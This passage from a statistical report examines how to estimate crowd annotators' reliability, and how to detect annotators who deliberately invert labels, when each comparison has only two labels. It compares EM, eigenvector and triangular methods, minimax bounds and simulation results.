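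The signs would be little better. The sum that determines the first person's sign pools about 44 peers and is quite informative, but the method uses it only for that person. About 78% of the others have no comparisons in common with that person and get a plus sign by convention, and most of the rest get their sign from a single shared comparison. Computing the same kind of pooled sum for each of them would have provided useful information.

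More overlap reduces the problem only gradually, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. Suppose every pair among 200 honest annotators shared ten comparisons. The true Cᵢⱼ would be 0.25 for each pair, but about 180 of the 19,900 pairs would agree on all ten by chance and have Ĉᵢⱼ = 1. Dividing by 1 instead of 0.25 halves the estimate of |θₖ|, even if the other two numbers in the identity are exact.

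### Starting from triples

The other algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, Algorithm 1, estimates a full confusion matrix for each annotator. Pairs of labels are generally not enough for that, as explained in the previous section, so the algorithm also uses triples. To reduce noise, it works with three large groups of annotators before estimating the matrices of individuals.

1. Divide the annotators into three groups. For each comparison and each group, record the share of the group's members who gave each possible label, counting those who didn't label it as zeros. This gives three short lists of numbers, Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃, for each comparison.
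2. Average the products of entries from two groups' lists over all comparisons. Because annotators err independently given the latent truth, these averages depend only on the groups' average confusion matrices and on how often each answer is the true one. They make it possible to convert Z₁ and Z₂ into lists that have the same expected values as Z₃, whatever the true answer is.
3. Multiply the two converted lists and average over comparisons to get the second moment M₂. Multiply all three lists and average to get the third moment M₃. If wₗ is the share of comparisons whose true answer is l, and μₗ is the expected value of Z₃ on those comparisons, then M₂ estimates the sum of wₗ μₗ ⊗ μₗ over the possible answers and M₃ estimates the sum of wₗ μₗ ⊗ μₗ ⊗ μₗ. (The symbol ⊗ stands for the table of all products of entries.)
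4. Find a matrix Q for which QᵀM₂Q is the identity matrix. This is whitening. Many different sets of vectors μₗ would produce the same M₂, but Q turns the right ones, after scaling by √wₗ, into perpendicular unit vectors.
5. Apply Q to M₃ as well. The result is a three-way table, or tensor, built from the same perpendicular vectors, and such a table has only one decomposition. To find one of the vectors, start with a random vector, multiply the table by it twice, rescale what comes out and repeat until it stops changing. Then subtract that vector's contribution and look for the next. Undoing the whitening gives wₗ and μₗ.
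6. Decide which answer each μₗ belongs to by looking for its largest entry. This relies on each group being right, on average, more often than it gives any particular wrong answer. Individual members can be worse than that.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with the groups' roles exchanged. Then, for each annotator, average the products of that person's labels with the list of a group they don't belong to. The result is the annotator's confusion matrix multiplied by quantities that are now known, so one can solve for the matrix.

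EM then starts from these matrices.

Each comparison contributes to M₃ a product of one entry from each group's list, and a group's list is all zeros if nobody in that group labelled the comparison. With two labels per comparison, at least one of the three groups always has no label, so every entry of M₃ is exactly zero and step 5 has nothing to decompose. Collecting more comparisons with two labels each wouldn't change this. A third label per comparison would make the algorithm usable but wasteful, because if the groups are equally large and the assignment is random, three labels come from three different groups only two times in nine.

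Jain and Oh avoid the grouping by putting all annotators' labels for a comparison into one long list and working with the moments of that list. Some blocks of these moments are missing, because an annotator's label multiplied by itself can't replace the product of two independent labels from that person. They fill in the missing blocks of the second moment by alternating minimization, which solves for one factor of the second-moment matrix at a time, and handle the third moment by least squares. Because their method uses the third moment, it also needs comparisons with at least three labels.

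### Using every pair at once

The remaining option for a project with two labels per comparison is to use all the pairs of annotators together, which a spectral method does by computing an eigenvector. The method starts by giving every annotator a score of 1. It then replaces each annotator's score with a weighted sum of the other annotators' scores, where each weight is the number of times the two annotators agreed minus the number of times they disagreed. It rescales the scores and repeats. The scores converge to the top eigenvector of the table of agreements minus disagreements, provided the table's largest eigenvalue is well separated from the others. An annotator scores high by agreeing with people who score high, or by disagreeing with people who score below zero.

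In the project of 200, an honest annotator should match about 31 peer labels and miss about 19, which gives an expected first-round score of 12.5. An annotator who inverts every label has an expected score of −12.5. Unlike the majority start, this one therefore gives such an annotator a negative score in the first round, barring bad luck. Later rounds weight each peer label by the score of the peer who gave it.

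The eigenvector approach to this problem began with comments on websites. Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, wanted to identify abusive posts from the votes of readers who might be careless or malicious. Their table has a row and a column for each item instead of each rater, and an entry counts how many raters gave two items the same vote, minus how many gave them different votes. If everyone rates everything, the expected table is

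κqqᵀ + (n − κ)I,

where q lists the true answers as +1 and −1, n is the number of raters, κ is the sum of all the θ², and I is the identity matrix. Its top eigenvector is q itself, so the signs of the observed table's top eigenvector estimate the answers. The raters' abilities can follow from the same decomposition. An eigenvector can equally well point the opposite way, and to settle this Ghosh and colleagues need one rater whom they know to be right more than half the time. They don't have to know how much more.

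Most of their analysis assumes complete ratings. In *Aggregating Crowdsourced Binary Ratings*, Dalvi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013) wanted a method for any pattern of assignments, and they used the table of annotators again. Annotators who label more comparisons also share more with others, so they get larger entries in the top eigenvector whether or not they are accurate. The paper offers two corrections. The first divides the top eigenvector of the table of agreements minus disagreements, entry by entry, by the top eigenvector of the table of shared comparisons. The second starts by dividing each pair's agreements minus disagreements by the number of comparisons they share, which gives Ĉᵢⱼ. It then divides the top eigenvector of that table by the top eigenvector of a table that has a one for each pair with any shared comparisons and a zero for every other pair. For the project of 200,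 the two corrections are almost the same, because nearly every pair that shares any comparisons shares only one.

The guarantee for these methods requires the largest eigenvalue of the table of shared comparisons to be much larger than the second largest, so it does not cover annotators who fall into clusters with few links between them. In the two-office example, the eigenvalues would be 100 and 90, so the case where EM can get stuck is also hard for the eigenvector methods. For such assignments, Dalvi and colleagues add a step that starts from the eigenvector estimate and repeatedly improves the fit, but they offer no guarantee for it.

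Dividing by the number of shared comparisons creates a problem of its own when the overlap is uneven. A pair with one shared comparison then gets as much say as a pair with 40, although its Ĉᵢⱼ is far noisier. Ma and colleagues deal with this by looking for the reliabilities that minimise

½ Σ Nᵢⱼ(Ĉᵢⱼ − θᵢθⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs who share a comparison. The variance of Ĉᵢⱼ is roughly proportional to 1/Nᵢⱼ, so the weights follow the usual rule for least squares with measurements of unequal quality. Apart from a constant, the sum is the same as giving each shared comparison its own squared error, so a pair with 40 shared comparisons counts as 40 separate observations.

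They minimise it by gradient descent, which means repeatedly moving each θᵢ a small distance in the direction that reduces the sum:

new θᵢ = θᵢ + η Σ Nᵢⱼ θⱼ(Ĉᵢⱼ − θᵢθⱼ), where η is the step size.

In their experiments, they project each estimate into a range that stops short of ±1 by 1/√n, where n is the number of labels the annotator gave. The estimate can't exceed 0.86 for an annotator with 50 labels, or 0.5 for one with four. Without this limit, an annotator with an estimated θ near 1 or −1 would dominate the weighted vote.

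Single comparisons do no harm in this method, because it never divides by one of them. Suppose the peers' reliabilities are already known to be 0.5. The sum is then smallest when

θᵢ = 2 × (matches − mismatches) / 50.

An annotator who matches 31 of 50 peer labels gets an estimate of 0.48, and one who matches 19 gets −0.48. These estimates depend mainly on the pooled count of matches. The weights hardly matter in the project of 200, where nearly every Nᵢⱼ is 1, but they would matter in a dataset where some pairs share dozens of comparisons and others share one.

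EM turns out to do nearly the same thing when each comparison has two labels. Replacing p with (1 + θ)/2 in the E-step and M-step above, and simplifying, gives

new θᵢ = θᵢ + (1 − θᵢ²) × the average over i's peer labels of θⱼ(Ĉᵢⱼ − θᵢθⱼ) / (1 − θᵢ²θⱼ²).

This contains the same term as the gradient step, θⱼ(Ĉᵢⱼ − θᵢθⱼ), but multiplies it by different positive factors. So EM also pools every peer label, and its weakness with sparse data comes from its starting values. Gradient descent has the same weakness, and it stops at the same false solution as EM if it starts the two offices at 0.75 and 0.25.

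Ma and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the right answer from a positive start if all the annotators' reliabilities are positive and their agreement rates are free of noise. To cover negative reliabilities, they take the absolute value of every Ĉᵢⱼ, estimate the sizes of the θs, and then restore the signs by following edges through the interaction graph. That would be a mistake in the project of 200, because nearly all the absolute values would be 1, which would erase the difference between 31 matches and 19. Restoring the signs would also be unreliable. Two honest annotators disagree on a single comparison 37.5% of the time, so following one edge would give the wrong sign 37.5% of the time, and following two would give the wrong sign 47% of the time. An organisation with data this sparse should keep the signs in the sum when minimising it, even though the proof doesn't cover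 that.

### How the methods compare in simulations

Simulations have the advantage that the true reliabilities are known. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 annotators and 1,000 items with two possible answers. Each annotator had two accuracies, one for each true answer, which the simulation drew independently and uniformly between 0.3 and 0.9. In the sparsest version, an annotator labelled each item with probability 0.2, so items had 20 labels on average. The errors in the inferred answers, averaged over ten runs, were:

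| Method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| EM with the start from Algorithm 1 | 7.64% |
| EM with the majority-vote start | 7.65% |
| Belief propagation, by Karger, Oh and Shah | 8.34% |
| Eigenvector method of Dalvi and colleagues | 10.49% |
| Eigenvector method of Ghosh and colleagues | 12.35% |
| Majority vote alone | 18.85% |

After ten rounds of EM, the starting point made practically no difference, although EM converged faster from the spectral one. The starting point may still matter on other data with two labels. Here the majority vote was already right on 81% of the items, even though the annotators' average accuracy was only 0.6, so EM had a good start either way. The table also counts wrong answers, and a method can infer answers well while misjudging some annotators.

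Bonald and Combes measured the error in the reliability estimates directly. They simulated 50 annotators, each of whom labelled an item with probability 0.25, and recorded the error in θ for the annotator the method judged worst. The first two cases below have 1,000 items and the others have 10,000. Each number is an average over 1,000 runs.

| True reliabilities | EM, spectral start, ten rounds | Triangular estimation | Eigenvectors, after dividing by overlap |
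|---|---|---|---|
| 25 annotators at 0.3, the rest guess | 0.041 | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| 25 annotators at 0.9, the rest guess | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.265 |
| One at 1, two at 0.55, the rest guess | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.459 |
| One at 1, two at 0.95, the rest guess | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.522 |
| Two at 0.9, two at −0.9, the rest at 0.02 | 0.389 | 0.061 | 0.222 |
| Two at 0.9, two at −0.9, the rest at 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.075 |

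EM with a spectral start was the most accurate method in five of the six cases. It failed in the fifth case, where two experts and two equally expert saboteurs cancel out and the sign depends on 46 people who are barely better than guessing. Bonald and Combes attribute the failure to the start and suggest starting EM from triangular estimation instead. The sixth case supports their explanation, since the error fell from 0.437 after one round of EM to 0.030 after ten. EM can therefore recover from a poor start if the data are good enough, but in the fifth case the error was still 0.389 after ten rounds.

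The eigenvector method of Ghosh and colleagues also did badly in most of these cases. It needs a trustworthy annotator to fix the eigenvector's sign, but the simulation shuffled the annotators before each run, so the annotator used for this was often guessing.

Dalvi and colleagues included a larger share of bad annotators. In one set of simulations, a third of the annotators were reliable, a third clicked at random and a third were "spammers", the paper's word for people who deliberately give wrong answers. The number of labels per person followed a power law, so a few people provided many of the labels. Majority vote and EM became less accurate when there were spammers, while the eigenvector method that first divides by overlap remained accurate across the settings. The comparison again measures errors in the inferred answers, but it suggests that EM is least dependable when sabotage is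 common.

All the designs whose overlap can be worked out are far from the project of 200:

| | Labels per comparison | Labels per annotator | Comparisons shared by two annotators | Peer labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, sparsest version | 20 | 200 | 40 | about 4,000 |
| Bonald and Combes, 1,000 items | 12.5 | 250 | 62.5 | about 3,100 |
| Bonald and Combes, 10,000 items | 12.5 | 2,500 | 625 | about 31,000 |
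| The project of 200 | 2 | 50 | 0.25 | 50 |

The fourth column matters most for methods that depend on individual pairs, such as triangular estimation. With only two labels per comparison, each of the 200 annotators would have to label about 8,000 comparisons for every pair to share 40, as in the sparsest simulation. Methods that pool depend more on the last column, where the gap is smaller but still a factor of at least 60.

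Ma and colleagues tested a setting closer to sparse data, with 11 annotators whose reliabilities ranged between −0.3 and 0.8. In one version, each annotator shared items only with two neighbours, forming a ring. No item in the ring can have had three labels, because the three annotators would then all have been neighbours of one another. Gradient descent still worked on the ring, but EM with a spectral start, which had been nearly as good on denser graphs, became much worse. They attribute this to the method's need for three labels per item.

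They also tested the weights in simulations with 300 items. When annotators who guessed did most of the labelling, weighting pairs by Nᵢⱼ gave 33% wrong answers, no better than equal weights, while weighting by the square of Nᵢⱼ gave 55%. When skilled annotators did most of the labelling, equal weights gave 17% wrong answers and the other two weightings each gave 9%. Only weighting by Nᵢⱼ did well in both situations.

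Even these simulations had far less noise per pair than the project of 200. The largest ring experiment had 330 items, or about 30 for each pair of neighbours if spread evenly. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues added errors of up to 0.2 to each product θᵢθⱼ, which they considered quite large, and found that they could still use gradient descent to infer the answers almost as well as if they had known the reliabilities. By comparison, when two honest annotators share a single comparison, the observed product is off by 0.75 if they agree and by 1.25 if they don't.

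## How small can the error of any estimate be?

With only 50 labels per annotator, some error would remain even if the organisation knew every right answer. Not knowing the answers adds more error. One can calculate both amounts from the one-coin model without choosing an algorithm.

### What the missing answers cost

Suppose the organisation had gold answers for all 50 comparisons that an honest annotator labelled. It would estimate the annotator's accuracy as the share of correct labels. The standard error of that share, which is the typical size of its random error, is

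√(p(1 − p)/L) = √(0.75 × 0.25/50) = 0.061.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the organisation would know the accuracy to within about 0.12. Other people's labels couldn't narrow this interval, because they carry no further information about the annotator once the answers are known.

Now replace each gold answer with a label from one peer whose reliability θⱼ is known. If the annotator matches a share a of these peer labels, the estimated accuracy is

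½ + (a − ½)/θⱼ.

An honest annotator matches an honest peer with probability 0.625, so the variance of a is 0.625 × 0.375/50, slightly more than the variance of the share of correct labels. Dividing by θⱼ = 0.5 then doubles every error, which quadruples the variance. Altogether the variance is five times as large as with known answers:

(0.625 × 0.375)/(0.5² × 0.75 × 0.25) = 5.

The standard error rises to 0.137 and the 95% interval widens to about ±0.27. The annotator would have to label 250 comparisons instead of 50 to bring the standard error back to 0.061.

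The factor depends on how good the annotators are. If the annotator and the peer have the same reliability θ, it is 1 + 1/θ², which is about 2.6 when both are 90% accurate and 26 when both are 60% accurate. Missing answers therefore harm the estimate most when the comparisons are hard.

More peers per comparison reduce the factor, because together they are a better substitute for the right answer. For honest annotators with 50 labels each and peers of known reliability, the one-coin model gives:

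| Labels per comparison | Variance relative to known answers | Standard error of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.067 |
| Answers known | 1 | 0.061 |

In practice the organisation doesn't know how reliable the peers are, but in the project of 200 this hardly matters. When assignment is random, an annotator's expected match rate depends only on the average reliability of the pool, which the organisation can estimate from all 5,000 comparisons. If annotators agree on 62.5% of them, the average θ is about 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.014. An error of that size shifts an honest annotator's estimated accuracy by less than 0.01, so counting matches has an error very close to 0.137.

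An organisation can report smaller errors by assuming more. Suppose it assumes that accuracies in the pool vary around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The estimate that is best on average then moves each raw estimate 88% of the way towards 0.75, and its typical error is 0.047. But guessing 0.75 for everyone would have a typical error of 0.05, so the labels barely reduce the error. An annotator who inverts every answer would get an estimate of about 0.69 instead of 0.25. The minimax error is worth studying for this reason, because an estimator can't do well in the worst case by guessing that everyone is typical.

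### When every comparison has many labels

Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on this worst-case error for annotators with full confusion matrices. Let μᵢₗ be the list of probabilities with which annotator i gives each label when l is the true answer. For any estimator, there are confusion matrices for which the expected squared error in μᵢₗ is at least

c · min{1, 1/(πᵢwₗn)},

where c is an unspecified constant, n is the number of comparisons, πᵢ is the share of them that annotator i labels, and wₗ is the share whose true answer is l. Since πᵢn is the annotator's own label count, πᵢwₗn is the number of labels that the annotator gave where l was the right answer. In the project of 200 it is 25. The number of colleagues doesn't appear, so hiring more of them can't push the error below this bound.

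Their upper bound has the same denominator. If EM starts close enough to the truth and certain conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared error is at most

48 log(2mk/δ)/(πᵢwₗn)

for all m annotators and k possible answers at once. The two bounds match except for the constants and the logarithm, so Zhang and colleagues call their algorithm optimal. It may look as if not knowing the answers costs nothing more than a constant factor, however few labels each comparison has.

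For the project of 200, with δ = 0.05, the upper bound is 48 × 9.68/25, or about 18.6. This guarantees nothing, because the squared distance between two lists of probabilities can't exceed 2. The bound would first drop below 2 at about 465 labels per annotator, and guaranteeing every probability to within 0.1 would take about 46,000. The one-coin version, which assumes that every annotator labels every item, is also uninformative. With 50 comparisons, it limits the error in p to 1.56, but that error can't exceed 1.

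The theorem's conditions rule out the project anyway. It requires the number of annotators m to be at least of the order of

[log(1/ρ) log(kn/δ) + log(mn)] / D̄.

Here ρ is a lower limit on every entry of the confusion matrices, and D̄ measures how well the average annotator's labels distinguish one true answer from another, counting comparisons that the annotator didn't label as contributing nothing. Multiplying D̄ by m gives the number of labels per comparison times the information in each label, which is ½ ln 3 = 0.549 for an honest annotator. The log(mn) term alone then requires

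r ≥ ln(200 × 5,000)/0.549 ≈ 25

labels per comparison, before constants, and the other term more than doubles this. Collecting more comparisons with two labels each makes the condition slightly harder to meet, because n is inside the logarithm.

The condition makes sense because the theorem also guarantees that every inferred answer will be right, so the organisation can grade annotators as if it had gold comparisons. Two labels per comparison are too few for that, since a quarter of the project's best guesses would be wrong.

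EM must also start with every entry of every confusion matrix within ρD̄/16 of its true value, which is less than 0.0001 in the project of 200. An organisation with estimates that accurate wouldn't need EM. These are sufficient conditions, so failing to meet them doesn't show that EM will fail. Zhang and colleagues also say that it might be possible to improve the constants behind the required number of items.

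Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, give a more exact result for the one-coin model when every annotator labels every item. As the numbers of annotators and items grow, the variance of the estimated accuracy approaches p(1 − p) divided by the number of items. This is the same variance as when the answers are known, so the factor of five has shrunk to one, as the table above suggests.

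Their conditions also require the number of items to be at least the square of the number of annotators times a logarithm. For 200 annotators, that means about 530,000 items, each labelled by all 200. One of the two answers must also be more common than the other by a fixed margin, because their starting estimate divides by that margin. Labels coded as "first response" and "second response" would fail this condition if the organisation randomises the order.

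### The worst crowd and the typical one

Bonald and Combes do not require every answer to be recovered. They assume that each of n annotators labels each of t items with the same probability α, and they describe a crowd by two numbers, a and b. For each annotator, they find the largest √|θᵢθⱼ| among pairs of other annotators with reliabilities θᵢ and θⱼ, and a is the smallest of these values. It is large if every annotator can be checked against two informative colleagues. The second number, b, is the sum of all the reliabilities.

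Their lower bound holds for any estimator. For some crowd that has at least these values of a and b, at least one annotator's estimated θ will be off by ε or more with probability at least δ, unless t exceeds both

T₁ = c₁(1 − a)/(α²a⁴ε²) · ln(1/4δ) and

T₂ = c₂(1 − a)⁴(n − 4)/(α²a²b²) · ln(1/4δ).

Their own method, triangular estimation, keeps every error below ε with probability 1 − δ once t exceeds both

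T₁′ = c₁′/(α²a⁴ε²) · ln(6n²/δ) and

T₂′ = c₂′n/(α²a²b²) · ln(4n²/δ).

Two annotators both label a given item with probability α², so α²t is the expected overlap of a pair. Estimating the size of θ thus takes an overlap of the order of 1/(a⁴ε²). With a = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, which is an error of 0.1 in accuracy, this is 400 shared comparisons per pair. The project of 200 has 0.25. (Labelling each comparison with probability 0.01 would give 0.5, because some comparisons would get three or more labels by chance.)

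The figure of 400 describes how the requirement grows and isn't a sample size. The lower bound, with the constant c₁ = 1/512 from its proof, rules out success at δ = 0.05 only when the overlap is below about 0.63. The constants in the lemmas behind the upper bound multiply to about 69,000, so that bound guarantees success only with at least about 425 million shared comparisons per pair. The actual requirement lies between these two figures, probably much nearer the lower one. In the easier of the paper's two simulations with an overlap of 62.5, the method's largest error averaged only 0.038.

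The lower bound comes from two especially difficult crowds. In one, only three annotators are informative. Suppose annotator 1 is perfect (θ = 1), annotators 2 and 3 have θ = 0.5, and the other 197 guess. Alternatively, annotator 1 has θ = 0.8 and annotators 2 and 3 have θ = 0.625. In both cases, multiplying annotator 1's θ by that of annotator 2 or 3 gives 0.5. Only the agreement between annotators 2 and 3 differs, at 62.5% in the first case and 69.5% in the second. To tell the cases apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the organisation would need about 490 comparisons labelled by both annotators 2 and 3. With random assignment and two labels per comparison, each of the 200 people would have to label nearly 100,000 comparisons to produce that overlap.

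The other difficult crowd, from their simulations, has two experts and two saboteurs who cancel out. Swapping the experts and the saboteurs changes only how often these four agree with the barely informative majority, and only very slightly. Bonald and Combes place the transition between hard and easy cases at a total reliability of about √n, which is about 14 for 200 annotators. The project's total of 99 is far above that.

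Most organisations don't hire crowds like these. In the project of 200, nearly every peer is informative, so an annotator's 50 peer labels can be pooled even though they come from about 44 people. This pooling is why the standard error can be 0.137 in accuracy, or 0.27 in θ, with an overlap of only 0.25 per pair. In the first hard crowd, most of the 50 peer labels would be random guesses.

The theorems also limit the largest error among all the annotators, which is a stricter criterion than the standard error of each estimate. With 200 estimates that each have a standard error of 0.137, the largest error will typically be nearly 0.4.

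Neither the bounds of Bonald and Combes nor the standard errors above allow for uneven overlap between annotators. Ma and colleagues published a bound in 2019 that does, for annotators who all have positive reliabilities. It grows as the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the signless Laplacian shrinks. For small changes xᵢ in the logarithms of the reliabilities, this matrix adds up

Σ Nᵢⱼ(xᵢ + xⱼ)²

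over all pairs, where Nᵢⱼ is again the overlap. Because xᵢ + xⱼ is the change in the logarithm of θᵢθⱼ, the smallest eigenvalue measures how visible the best-hidden change in the reliabilities would be.

The eigenvalue is zero for a bipartite graph, because the rescaling described earlier leaves every product unchanged. If the organisation pairs contractors with in-house reviewers and sends only a few comparisons to a pair of contractors instead, the eigenvalue is positive but small. The reliabilities are then identifiable in principle, but a little noise in the agreement rates can change the estimates a lot.

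This bound is still of no use for the project of 200, because it is proportional to the largest error in any single pair's observed product θᵢθⱼ, and the theorem requires that error to be small. When pairs share one comparison, the error is about as large as it can be. The bound also does not account for the accuracy gained by pooling many inaccurate pairs, the only approach that works with data this sparse.

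### When evidence from peers' peers helps

Counting matches treats all peers alike. EM and the eigenvector methods try to do better by learning which peers are reliable, and for that they rely on the peers' own peers. Whether this indirect evidence is worth using depends on a threshold in Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, who studied random assignment in which every annotator labels L items and every item gets r labels:

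(r − 1)(L − 1)q² = 1, where q is the mean of θ².

A rough argument shows where it comes from. Each annotator who labelled a comparison links it to the L − 1 other comparisons that person labelled, and each of those links to its r − 1 other annotators. Each such step multiplies the number of pieces of evidence by (r − 1)(L − 1) but weakens each piece by a factor of q on average. Adding N independent pieces makes the signal N times as large and the noise only √N times as large, so each step multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by q√((r − 1)(L − 1)). If this factor is below 1, the more distant evidence is mostly noise.

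In the project of 200, q is 0.25, and the saboteur doesn't change it because θ² is the same for 0.5 and −0.5. The left-hand side is 1 × 49 × 0.0625 = 3.06, well above 1. If each annotator labelled only 10 comparisons, it would be 0.56. With two labels per comparison, it reaches 1 at 17 labels per annotator. That number is sensitive to skill, and would rise to about 50 if everybody's accuracy were 0.69 instead of 0.75.

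Karger and colleagues prove that above the threshold, their algorithm's share of wrong answers falls exponentially as labels per item increase. For the project of 200, though, their bound guarantees only that at most 95% of answers are wrong, while tossing a coin would get about 50% wrong. In simulations below the threshold, they observed but didn't prove that each iteration after the first made the inferred answers worse, so it was better to stop after the first, which is essentially a majority vote. They saw similar behaviour in other algorithms, including EM.

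The threshold predicted their experiments fairly well. In a simulation with q = 0.3 and L = r, the predicted threshold was 4.3 labels per item, and their algorithm started to beat the majority vote at five. They then paid 28 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 50 times which of two colours was more similar to a third. They estimated q at about 0.175, which put the threshold at about five labels, but their algorithm needed about eight to beat the majority vote.

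These results concern how well one can infer answers. Estimates of an annotator's reliability don't suddenly fail at the threshold if the organisation assumes that the pool is right more often than wrong. Counting matches with 10 labels per annotator has a standard error of 0.306. That is very imprecise, but it is √5 times the figure for 50 labels, as expected from a sample one-fifth the size. Below the threshold, an organisation should probably count all peers equally, because it can't learn enough about them to weight them well.

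### More labels per comparison or more per annotator?

Fewer inferred answers are wrong when each comparison gets more labels, but an annotator's estimated accuracy becomes more precise mainly when that annotator labels more comparisons.

In the project of 200, individual accuracy can be estimated more precisely even when more of the inferred answers are wrong. Suppose the organisation collects ten labels per comparison instead of two, but each annotator still labels 50 comparisons. A majority vote among honest annotators would then be wrong about 5% of the time, down from 25%. The standard error of an individual's estimated accuracy would fall from 0.137 to 0.067, and adding more annotators per comparison could not bring it below 0.061. If each annotator instead labels 500 comparisons, with two labels on each, the standard error falls to 0.043, although a quarter of the inferred answers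 are still wrong.

Karger and colleagues show that, for the worst pool of annotators with a given q, any algorithm needs at least about ln(1/(2ε))/(2q) labels per item to get the share of wrong answers down to ε. With q = 0.25, reaching 1% takes at least eight labels per item. The number of labels a majority vote needs grows with 1/q² instead of 1/q, so it needs many more when many annotators guess.

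Gao and Zhou find that when every annotator labels every item, the error falls exponentially with the number of annotators. The exponent is proportional to the larger of two quantities. One is the mean of θ², which is the larger when a few experts work among many guessers. The other depends on average ability and is the larger when all annotators are similarly accurate. In both quantities, an annotator with an accuracy of 0.25 counts as much as one with an accuracy of 0.75.

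These rates depend on the one-coin model being right. Gao and Zhou describe a crowd in which half the annotators are right 80% of the time on one type of item and guess on a rare second type, while the other half do the opposite. The Dawid–Skene estimate gives more weight to the specialists in the common type, even on the rare items. As the data grow, the error of a majority vote falls exponentially, but the error of the Dawid–Skene estimate can't. Each annotator in this crowd has a different accuracy on each type of item, so a single accuracy estimate, even with a small standard error, would be a poor guide to how that person does on a particular type of comparison.

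*Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) also derives a lower bound on the error of inferred answers, but its simulations are more relevant to sparse data. They used 1,000 tasks and 100 annotators, up to half of whom were adversaries. Honest annotators were right about 91% of the time and adversaries about 9%. When each annotator labelled 100 tasks, the Dawid–Skene model inferred the answers well even with many adversaries. With two or ten labels per annotator, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Even ten labels per annotator meant only one label per task on average, so there was very little agreement to learn from.

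Their alternative was to sort annotators into a few clusters and estimate one confusion matrix per cluster, and its accuracy remained high even with two or ten labels per person. Each matrix is estimated from the labels of everyone in the cluster, so the method avoids the limit set by an individual's own labels, but it has to assume that annotators come in a few types. The simulation suited that assumption because its two types were very different. Seven in ten tasks also had the same right answer, so even a single label carried some information about who had given it. By contrast, a saboteur who inverts one comparison in ten has an accuracy of 0.70 and would probably end up in the same cluster as the honest annotators, whose accuracy is 0.75.

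## How many overlapping labels does it take to single out a malicious annotator?

With 50 peer labels, an annotator's estimated accuracy has a standard error of 0.137. That is too imprecise for ranking honest people, but it might be enough to expose somebody who inverts every label. An honest annotator has an accuracy of 0.75 and an inverter 0.25, a gap of more than three and a half standard errors. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) likewise notes that wide confidence intervals can still separate people who guess from good workers. The organisation needs to know how many peer labels it takes to separate honest annotators from saboteurs, and what it can conclude about somebody who does badly.

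### Counting matches as a test

The simplest test counts how many peer labels an annotator matches and flags anyone at or below a cutoff. If all peers are equally reliable, this count contains all the useful information in the comparison. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a closely related case, in which an expert checks n of an annotator's preference labels. The annotator judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and clicks at random on the rest. The number of agreements follows a binomial distribution with success probability (1 + c̄η)/2, where c̄ measures how strongly the annotator's preferences coincide with the expert's. If c̄ is known, a cutoff on the number of agreements catches careless annotators at least as often as any other test on the agreements with the same rate of false alarms. The same reasoning covers peers in the one-coin model,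 where θθ̄ replaces c̄η and θ̄ is the peers' average reliability. It also covers negative values of θ, which a model of carelessness leaves out.

Let q₀ be the probability that an honest annotator matches a peer label, and q₁ the probability that a saboteur does. After n peer labels, an honest annotator's match rate has mean q₀ and standard deviation √(q₀(1 − q₀)/n). Suppose the organisation accepts one false accusation per 1,000 honest annotators. One value in 1,000 from a normal distribution lies more than 3.09 standard deviations below the mean, so the cutoff is

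q₀ − 3.09 √(q₀(1 − q₀)/n).

Suppose it also wants the test to catch a saboteur 90% of the time (a power of 90%). The cutoff must then be at least 1.28 of the saboteur's standard deviations above q₁. Setting the two conditions equal and solving for n gives

n = [ (3.09 √(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 1.28 √(q₁(1 − q₁))) / (q₀ − q₁) ]².

For an honest annotator with an accuracy of 0.75 and equally accurate peers, q₀ is 0.625. An equally skilled annotator who inverts a share f of their labels has q₁ = 0.625 − 0.25f. If they invert every label (f = 1), both square roots are 0.484 and the gap is 0.25, so n = (4.37 × 0.484/0.25)², or about 72. The table gives other cases. These figures were calculated for this report from the one-coin model, assuming the organisation knows the peers' average reliability. The last column gives exact binomial probabilities for a rule that flags anyone with 20 or fewer matches out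 of 50.

| Behaviour | Probability of a match | Peer labels needed | Chance of being flagged with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 62.5% | – | 0.1% |
| Inverts every label | 37.5% | 72 | 70% |
| Clicks at random, or inverts half | 50% | 290 | 10% |
| Inverts a quarter | 56.25% | 1,160 | 1.5% |
| Inverts a tenth | 60% | 7,200 | 0.3% |

The number of labels needed is about 72/f², where f is the share of labels the annotator inverts. Halving f halves the gap between q₀ and q₁ but hardly changes the noise, so detecting the gap takes about four times as many labels. It takes about 7,200 labels to detect an annotator who inverts one label in 10, and about 28,800 for one who inverts one in 20. Even 7,200 is nearly three quarters of the labels that all 200 annotators produce together.

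The normal approximation is slightly optimistic. Under exact binomial calculations, detecting a full inverter requires 77 peer labels, with a cutoff of 34 matches, and detecting a random clicker requires about 300. For an annotator who inverts a tenth of their labels, the correction is below 1%. In the project of 200, the test catches a full inverter 71% of the time under the approximation and 70% under the exact calculation. The exact figure uses a cutoff of 20 matches, which flags 1.03 honest annotators per 1,000, slightly more than the organisation wanted. Lowering the cutoff to 19 reduces this to 0.38 per 1,000, but the test then catches the inverter only 59% of the time.

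The test would need far fewer labels if the correct answers were known. An honest annotator gets 75% of gold comparisons right and a full inverter gets 25%, so the same formula gives about 15 labels. This is consistent with needing five times as many labels when annotators are compared with peers instead of known answers.

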